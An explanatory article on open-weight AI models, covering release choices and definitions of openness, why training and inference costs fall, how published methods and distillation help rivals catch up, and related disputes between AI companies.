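# Open Foundation Models and the Spread of Powerful AI Capabilities

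## What does it mean for a foundation model to be open?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best known. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own computers and let people use them only through a service. Because anyone can run, alter and share a published model, the decision to publish affects how soon a new capability spreads from the few companies that can afford to build it to everybody else. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about whether that spread is mostly good. They also use the word "open" to mean several different things, which complicates the debate.

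### Weights, and what people can do with them

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer shows the network a piece of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on more than 100 experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

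Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous ones. A hospital might use it to adapt a general model to radiological images. Inference is the use of the model. A person types a request, and a computer calculates the reply from the weights without changing them.

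Training a model produces a file of weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) reports a download size of 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight. Anyone who copies the file gets the trained model without paying for the training.

The user of a hosted service never handles the model's weights. Their requests go to the provider's computers, which run the model and send back text. The provider can keep a record of the exchange, close the account, or change the model for everyone at once. Someone who has the weights can run the model without a provider, even on a machine with no internet connection, so that medical records stay in the building. They can keep the same version for as long as they like. They can also look inside the model, which some research on how models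 work requires, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They can fine-tune it for a language with few speakers or to stop refusing requests, and they can give copies to other people.

OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its service, so fine-tuning alone does not distinguish open models from closed ones. But OpenAI can still watch what those customers do and cut them off. A download also does not include everything that surrounds a commercial model. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing, and many such systems have filters that block harmful requests or answers. These filters are separate from the weights, so somebody who downloads a model gets only the safeguards that training built into the weights.

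### The range of release choices

Models can be open to different degrees, from one that nobody outside the company can use to one that outsiders could rebuild. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an app, access through a programming interface (an API, which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Staged release is a timetable for moving along the gradient. Apps and APIs both leave the weights with the developer. Solaiman also treats selective access as a separate decision that can apply at several levels. Five choices cover most cases that matter for the spread of capabilities.

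| Release choice | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Read whatever the developer publishes about the model | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Selected partners | Use the model, if the developer approves them | Who has access, and for how long | Anthropic's Mythos |
| Public service | Send requests, and sometimes fine-tune through the service | Filters, monitoring, updates, withdrawal | Midjourney, GPT-5 |
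| Downloadable weights | Run, change, copy and share the model | Only what it publishes next | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | Also study and repeat the training | Only what it publishes next | GPT-J, OLMo |

In Solaiman's view, a more open release makes the model easier for outsiders to audit but leaves the developer less able to deal with misuse. Solaiman also saw a drawback to closed release, which leaves decisions about a powerful technology, including what a model should refuse, to a handful of rich companies.

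Some steps toward openness are larger than others. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) puts the critical boundary between hosted access and downloadable weights. A developer that hosts its model can update its filters, revoke access, study patterns of use or shut the model down, but it can do none of these things once the weights are downloadable. As an example of restraint, Zhang cites Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public in 2026 because of concerns about hacking.

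Restricting a model to selected partners works best while the model stays on the developer's servers. Some developers have instead sent the weights to approved researchers. Solaiman warned that this is unreliable because the developer cannot see whether a recipient passes them on. It still makes the weights slightly harder for others to get.

### Access, transparency and permission

People who call a model open may be talking about access (outsiders can get the weights), transparency (outsiders know how the developer made and tested the model) or permission (the licence lets them do what they want with it). A model can easily be open in one of these senses but not the others.

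Meta's Llama 4 is easy to access but much less transparent. Anyone can download the weights, but Meta's Llama releases include only the code for running the models, not for training them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework. Developers of closed models often publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, so a reader may learn more about the testing of a closed model than of an open one.

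Solaiman divides the materials that make a model transparent into two kinds. Some, such as evaluation results and a description of the training data, help outsiders analyse risks. Developers withhold these because of concerns about privacy, consent or intellectual property. Others, such as training code and training settings, help outsiders replicate the model, and developers withhold them for fear of competitors and misuse.

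How open BLOOM is depends on which sense of "open" one uses. More than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project developed this multilingual language model in public and released its weights, data and code. Solaiman therefore classifies it as "fully open". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it one level lower because its licence restricts how people may use it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* say it would probably qualify as open source if its developers changed the legal terms. All three descriptions are correct, because BLOOM is open in access and transparency but partly closed in permission.

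The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and it has written a counterpart for AI. Under version 1.0 of that definition, the Open Source Initiative requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms real, the developer must supply three things:

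- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The words "for any purpose" have a consequence that surprises people. A licence that forbids harmful uses, however sensible the list, disqualifies the model.

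The third requirement is the contested one, because it asks for a full description of the data but not always for the data itself. Critics object that without the data nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a model. The Open Source Initiative replies that the law often lets developers train on material they may not share, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that its volunteer reviewers judged the training and data-processing code more important than the data for modifying a model. This is a reasonable answer for people who want to modify a model, but a weaker one for people who want to study it, because they cannot search a dataset when they have only its description.

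Most models called "open source" still fall short of this softer standard. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components or their legal terms. The better-known models mostly failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) later examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data information the definition requires. There are exceptions outside that sample. For example, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. But nearly all prominent downloadable models are more accurately called "open-weight".

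For the spread of capabilities, access to a model's weights matters more than transparency or licensing. A person with the weights can use the model without knowing what went into it, and largely regardless of what the licence allows. Özcan and colleagues (2025) mention allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although Meta's licence prohibited this. Licences do restrain companies with lawyers and a reputation to lose, but they do little to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

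### Why nobody can undo a release

Once people have downloaded a weights file, the developer cannot reach their copies, so open-weight models "come with no undo button" (Özcan et al.). Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their models, can take a page down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers. Determined misusers can still look for a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere.

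Flaws are hard to fix for the same reason. A company that discovers a flaw in its hosted model can quickly correct it for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep using it. The developer may not even learn of a problem because, as Tse and colleagues note, it can no longer observe how people use the model or trace abuse to its source.

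A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. This gives some reason to wait when the risks are unclear, though how strong a reason depends on what would be lost by waiting and how soon someone else will publish something similar. A release can also be irreversible without doing much harm. The weights of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, are as impossible to recall as those of Kimi K3, but they cause little concern today. Keeping a model closed is not entirely secure either, because its weights can leak or be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025.

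### From GPT-2 to Ergo

OpenAI made release policy a public question with GPT-2. In 2019 the company released the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases. Some researchers objected to this staged approach, and others still recommend it. Solaiman found that in the years that followed, developers more often closed or limited access to their language models. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to stay closed.

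A staged release requires keeping the weights private until the developer is ready to publish them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Solaiman had described this weakness of gated downloads, also in February. Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available for general download in July 2023, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes that date in a timeline of important open-weight releases.

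In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems in explicit steps before it answers. R1 performed comparably to o1, a closed OpenAI model of the same type, on several benchmarks. Unlike the LLaMA leak, this release was deliberate, and it made a model close to the best commercial models freely available. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

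Open models tended to be small until the releases of 2026. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on its Kimi blog in mid-July, and on 27 July it released the weights for anyone to download, fine-tune and deploy (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, three weeks after a preview. According to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026), it used those weeks to train the model further, guided by customers' feedback. Both delays were much shorter than OpenAI's nine months in 2019, and at least Mistral's had a different purpose. In early November Moonshot AI released a stronger model, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls its flagship.

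The newest large release is Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model for programming and office tasks. Amazon (2026) introduced it on 1 December, accurately, as "a fully open-weights model". People can run Ergo on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data, but KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) points out that Amazon's custom licence, though generous, is not open-source. According to KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model*, firms that sell hosted access to Ergo need a separate agreement once their group's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Two days after the launch, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) placed Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Ergo 177 days behind.

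Anyone may download these models, but few people could run any of them at home. Even the compressed version of Mistral Large 4 needs four of Nvidia's data-centre processors, and Kimi K3 would not fit on the disk of an ordinary laptop. Users have to buy or rent expensive machines to run them.

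## Why do capabilities that were once expensive become cheap?

Training an AI model costs money, and so does running it each time someone uses it. Both costs tend to fall quickly. In 2017, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. Four years later it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple mathematical model of how such falls spread capabilities. It deals with the cost of training, which determines who can make a capable model for themselves. The cost of use, which has fallen at a different rate, determines how much people can do with a model once they have it.

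### From dollars to performance

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. A developer spends i dollars on training compute, the computation that goes into making a model. Hardware price performance, f_h, is the function that converts those dollars into b, a number of operations:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, is the function that converts the operations into p, the performance of the finished model:

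p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives performance in terms of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something practical the model can do, such as solving a programming problem. Performance rises continuously with compute, but a capability may appear quite suddenly once performance passes some level.

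Both functions improve over time. The amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach that ImageNet score every nine months. A fixed budget i therefore buys higher performance p each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

The access effect occurs because the same investment buys more performance each year. If it takes i dollars to reach performance p this year, i dollars will buy more than p next year, so a smaller sum will be enough to reach p. The price of any given level of performance therefore falls each year, and more developers can afford it.

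### Why leaders can stay ahead

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability costs $1 billion to train today and that this cost falls to a third of its previous level each year. After t years, it costs $1 billion divided by 3^t. A developer with $10 million can afford it once 3^t reaches 100, after ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2, years. A group with $100,000 has to wait about 8.4 years.

The first developer benefits from the same improvements. If it keeps spending $1 billion, after 4.2 years it can train a model that would cost $100 billion with today's chips and methods, so it is still ahead when the smaller developer reaches the old frontier. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before many others can reproduce a new capability the "critical period", and they want governments and leading developers to use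 it to prepare defences.

This simple version assumes that every developer's budget stays constant, but the leaders' budgets have grown enormously even as training became more efficient. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, was trained with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models and performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B. The research group Epoch AI argued that V3's methods should also improve much larger training runs, making those runs more attractive, while many commentators concluded that AI companies would now need fewer chips. Spending has since risen, as Epoch AI expected. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

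When the leading developer spends more, its lead grows, but other developers don't have to wait longer to reach a given capability. If the leader in the example also tripled its spending every year, after 4.2 years it could afford a training run worth 10,000 times the original one. The smaller developer would still reach the old capability after 4.2 years, because its wait depends only on its own budget and the cost of the capability. If it doubled its budget every year, it would get there in 2.6 years.

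Secret methods lengthen the wait. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies also design their own chips, which they can probably use for less than outside customers pay. If the smaller developer's methods require ten times as much computation as the leader's, its wait in the example grows from 4.2 to 6.3 years, unless a leak, a departing employee or an independent discovery closes the gap first.

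A performance ceiling, by contrast, shrinks the lead. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending on that task now improves accuracy very little, and anyone who catches up stays level with the leaders. Quickly diminishing returns have a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues add that a small remaining lead can still be valuable where people compete directly, as in trading or litigation. Leaders might also use a better model for defence. But no lead stops others from eventually reaching the level at which a capability becomes dangerous.

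### How fast training is getting cheaper

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives commonly cited rates of improvement of about 1.3-fold a year for hardware price performance and about threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency. With the algorithmic gains alone, a training run that required 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 two years later. Together, the two improvements cut the cost of training almost fourfold each year.

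The algorithmic figure is less certain than the hardware one, which is fairly solid. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Such estimates usually require knowing how much compute each model used, how capable it was and when it came out. Developers often keep the compute figure secret, and models soon score too highly on a benchmark for it to track further progress. The post's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match an older one's capability with less compute. Its median estimate is also close to tenfold, but it rests on so few cases that the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

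Controlled experiments have produced lower figures. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly documented training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed individual innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed, then extrapolated to large ones. Neither experiment covers the later stages of training that teach models to reason through problems, which have produced many recent gains, so their figures are probably too low for today's leading models.

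| Estimate | Basis | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Wait in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 10.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Comparison of released models | About 10-fold | 2 years |
| Epoch AI | One author's judgement of the evidence | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |

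The last column shows how long the developer with $10 million would wait at each rate. It leaves out cheaper hardware, which would shorten every wait somewhat. The direction of the trend is clear, but the critical period could last a little over a year or most of a decade, a difference that matters to a government planning its defences.

### Does compute determine performance?

The formula's only input is money spent on compute, though Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that training also takes skilled engineers and enough data. The question is how much this simplification matters.

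Better training methods matter fairly little at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It used a regression to attribute differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, to training compute, progress shared by the whole field, each developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress made training only 7.5 times more efficient.

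Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the variation. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result. Even within a single company, an unusually efficient model might use 41 times less than an unusually inefficient one. A developer's budget is therefore a good guide to whether it can lead the field, but it doesn't reliably predict when the developer will reach a level others passed long ago.

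Data accounts for part of the difference. Patel and Han found that better data made training 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes made it only 3.7 times more efficient. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, so the balance may differ at the frontier. Much of the algorithmic efficiency in the formula may still come from better data, which can be expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. That spending is not included in i, so the developer with $10 million for compute would need more than $10 million in total.

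### Do all developers gain equally?

Gundlach and colleagues found that the other main assumption, that an improvement helps everyone by the same factor, has not held for the most important improvements. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the LSTM design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Most of the other changes they tested gave the same small benefit at every size.

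One estimate is that algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 made training about 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of large 2023 models, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for a run of 10^16 operations. The smaller gain is less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period. If this is right, new algorithms have helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones, and the access effect is weaker than the headline rates imply.

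There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the estimate for large models extrapolates the trend across several orders of magnitude. A run of 10^16 operations is also tiny compared with GPT-4's, which took more than 10^25. A developer with $10 million works at a scale where much of the benefit should be available.

Mertens and colleagues also found very large gains among small models. In their data, the compute that major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, and it fell nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Both results can be true because Gundlach and colleagues measured designs and training recipes, while Mertens and colleagues counted any way of reaching the same score, including better data and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Small developers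 may gain little from a new design but a great deal from what larger developers have already built.

### What publishing the weights changes

These waits apply only to developers who train their own models. If the first developer publishes its weights, nobody else has to pay for the training. In the example, the company with $10 million and the group with $100,000 can both have the capability on the day of the release, instead of waiting 4.2 and 8.4 years, if they can afford to run the model. They also don't need the developer's secret methods, because the weights contain the result of those methods.

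Publishing a model therefore saves the most time for people who would otherwise have waited many years to be able to train it. The time saved depends on the disputed rates above. A release saves the company with $10 million two years if training costs fall tenfold a year, and more than six years if they fall twofold.

### The cost of use

Once a model's weights are public, users don't have to pay to train it, but they still have to pay for inference, which can be expensive when a capability is new. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a hypothetical AI that can do a difficult programming job at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later.

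Measured costs have fallen about that fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI released a reasoning model that could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

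Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors match it. The rate also varies widely between tests, even within one subject. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold on another.

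Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly. List prices per token, the fragment of text by which providers charge, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, after adjusting for the models' capability. Most of the gap arises because Zhu's index covers models of every quality, while Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest model that reached a given score. Somebody who wants a particular capability can choose the cheapest model that has it, so Roodman and Bye's measure is the better guide to diffusion. Their estimate of a 13-fold fall per year may still be too high, since even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell more slowly than that. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but had token counts for too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold figure.

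In Zhu's data, the price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year, and nearly all the savings came when companies introduced new models. Someone who downloaded a model's weights in January 2025 still has the same file, and running it gets cheaper only as chips and the software for running models improve. To benefit from the 13-fold fall, they need somebody to train a more efficient model of the same ability and release it for download.

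## Does publishing methods and results help others catch up?

Developers who want to train a more efficient model can start from what others have published. Even a company that keeps its weights private may describe the model's design, its training data and methods, and its test results. As Solaiman noted, some of this information helps others build similar models, and some helps regulators, researchers and customers judge whether the model is safe and the company responsible; several kinds of disclosure do both.

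### Who benefits from which disclosures

| Disclosure | Use to imitators | Use to overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Model design, training stages and settings | Saves experiments | Little, except to researchers who study how models work |
| Methods for filtering data | Saves experiments | Some, for instance in checking whether private data was removed |
| Sources of training data | Shows what to collect | Lets copyright holders and privacy regulators check it |
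| Training compute | Shows what a copy would cost | Helps in estimating energy use and applying rules that start at a certain amount of compute |
| Capability tests | Shows which approaches are worth paying for | Shows what the model can do |
| Risk tests and tests of safeguards | Little | Shows what could go wrong, and how well the protections work |
| Incident reports and usage data | Little, apart from market information | Shows what happens after release |

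Publishing capability test scores can help rivals catch up even though the scores contain no instructions, because a rival may conclude from them that an approach is worth spending tens of millions of dollars on.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured how much of this information large developers make public. They scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators: 34 about the resources that went into the company's main model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately, and the companies could then dispute the result. This edition, published in December 2025, is the latest listed in the project's summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*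 (2025).

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two figures are not fully comparable. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, kept only 9 unchanged and made some of the others stricter. They also added four companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney), none of which scored above 32. Without those four, the average is about 49, so adding them accounts for about half of the fall. Some of the decline does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

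The five companies whose main model was open-weight scored 50 on average, compared with 35 for the eight with closed models. But IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) account for the whole difference. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, have far more influence among open developers than IBM or AI21, but they averaged about 30 and all finished in the bottom half.

Companies publish different kinds of information, which their total scores don't show. DeepSeek earned 75% of the points for information about the model itself, which helps imitators, while OpenAI earned none. OpenAI earned 71% of the points for information about monitoring after release, which helps overseers, while DeepSeek earned none. The 13 companies disclosed least about resources such as data and compute, averaging 9.2 points out of 34. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure.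 Companies were much more willing to publicize what their models could do. Twelve published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

### How others reproduced GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. The paper described the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights. Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), examines how others caught up. Alphabet's DeepMind had a better model within seven months. A group at Meta was the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed. Its model, OPT-175B, appeared after 23 months and scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average.

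Cottier attributes the long wait mainly to the cost of compute, and secondarily to a shortage of people who had trained models of this size. GPT-3 cost an estimated $49 million in compute, including experiments and failed attempts. Two years later, Meta needed about $6 million for OPT-175B, partly because it had better chips. Collecting the data for GPT-3 would have cost well under $1 million, and most of the necessary ideas were already public.

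Published details saved imitators only a little time. EleutherAI, an independent research group, copied GPT-3's settings for a smaller model instead of searching for its own, and Cottier estimates that this saved about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but delayed Meta, with its larger staff, by only about two weeks. Publishing all the settings of such a model saves an imitator roughly 8% of the compute.

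These are one researcher's estimates, and the ranges are wide (the 8% could be from 1% to 20%). They also measure the value of one more disclosure when nearly everything else is public. If OpenAI, Google and the universities had kept all their methods secret for years, the effect could have been far larger.

The announcement of GPT-3 seems to have mattered more than the details. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, the data and the chips. In Cottier's account, they did not realise how useful such a large language model would be, or how predictably performance would improve with size, until they saw OpenAI's results. If OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, Cottier thinks another developer would have made an equivalent discovery about six months later, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

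### How reasoning models spread

Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 spread faster. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how to train it. Within months, several other developers had their own, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

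DeepSeek did publish its method. It gave its model problems in mathematics and programming with answers that a computer could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program gave each answer a reward, r. The training algorithm then compared each reward with the others in the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer earns one point, each right answer has an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Calculating A this way let DeepSeek avoid training the second network that the usual method required to estimate how good each answer was.

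DeepSeek's published account of its method was incomplete. When Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a model with 32 billion parameters in *DAPO*, the model scored 30% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported with the same starting model. They reached 50% after working out several improvements, and then published their code and data.

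It is hard to say how much R1's paper contributed to the spread of reasoning models after January 2025, because DeepSeek released the weights at the same time. But R1 and other early followers appeared while o1's method was still secret, so knowing that such a model was possible was enough for skilled teams to work out how to build one. Similarly, a small academic team had limited public information about AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but came close to reproducing it within seven months.

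Imitators still need compute, even if they understand the leader's methods well. Epoch AI points out that a new training run might take three months, and the leaders make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply look up what works. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish.

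### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival made it. This is distillation, a word with a technical and a looser meaning. In the technical sense, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Training minimises

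L = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60% and "physician" 30%, the student learns about both words, whereas a sentence in a book would show it only one.

Commercial services generally do not reveal all these probabilities. Most people now use "distillation" more loosely, to mean any training on a stronger model's outputs. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks "synthetic data" would be a better name for this. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts or generate problems for it to train on.

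Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of its output, a tiny fraction of what pre-training requires.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, distilled its Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts. DeepSeek asked Claude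 in some requests to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade answers. Anthropic says it traced the traffic through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, which had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot AI (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). That month China's Commerce Ministry rejected similar claims by US agencies, saying that distillation is a neutral technique which American companies use as well (Chen and Li, 2026, *China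 dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. The most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot AI employee who was not speaking for the company. He said Fable 5 became public only two weeks before K3's launch, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. That timing is good evidence against K3 being essentially a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution late in training. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so a determined company could collect a lot of outputs in two weeks. The timing also has no bearing on Anthropic's complaint in February, which concerned earlier Claude models.

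### How much does distillation explain?

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has a commercial interest in saying so, and it uses the claim to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Its own figures support the claim better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would be enough to help it a great deal. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long, it collected little more than 1 billion, less than the amount needed to distil R1, so Claude's answers may hardly have helped it.

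Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute. For a narrow skill, such as answering questions on one mathematics test, it can reduce the compute needed a hundredfold or more. But Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a gap that size. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere. To get good reasoning across many tasks, their developers still have to run large-scale trial-and-error training of the kind DeepSeek described. Leading developers can also keep their best models private.

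Lambert is also sceptical, calling distillation useful but "not a panacea" in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). He predicts that restricting it would not decide the balance between open and closed models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt small independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data.

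Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, adds that the best open-weight models are now good enough that developers no longer need Claude or GPT as teachers. That weakens the accusation against any particular company, but closed models may still have contributed indirectly. If an open teacher learned partly from Claude, its students benefit from Claude too.

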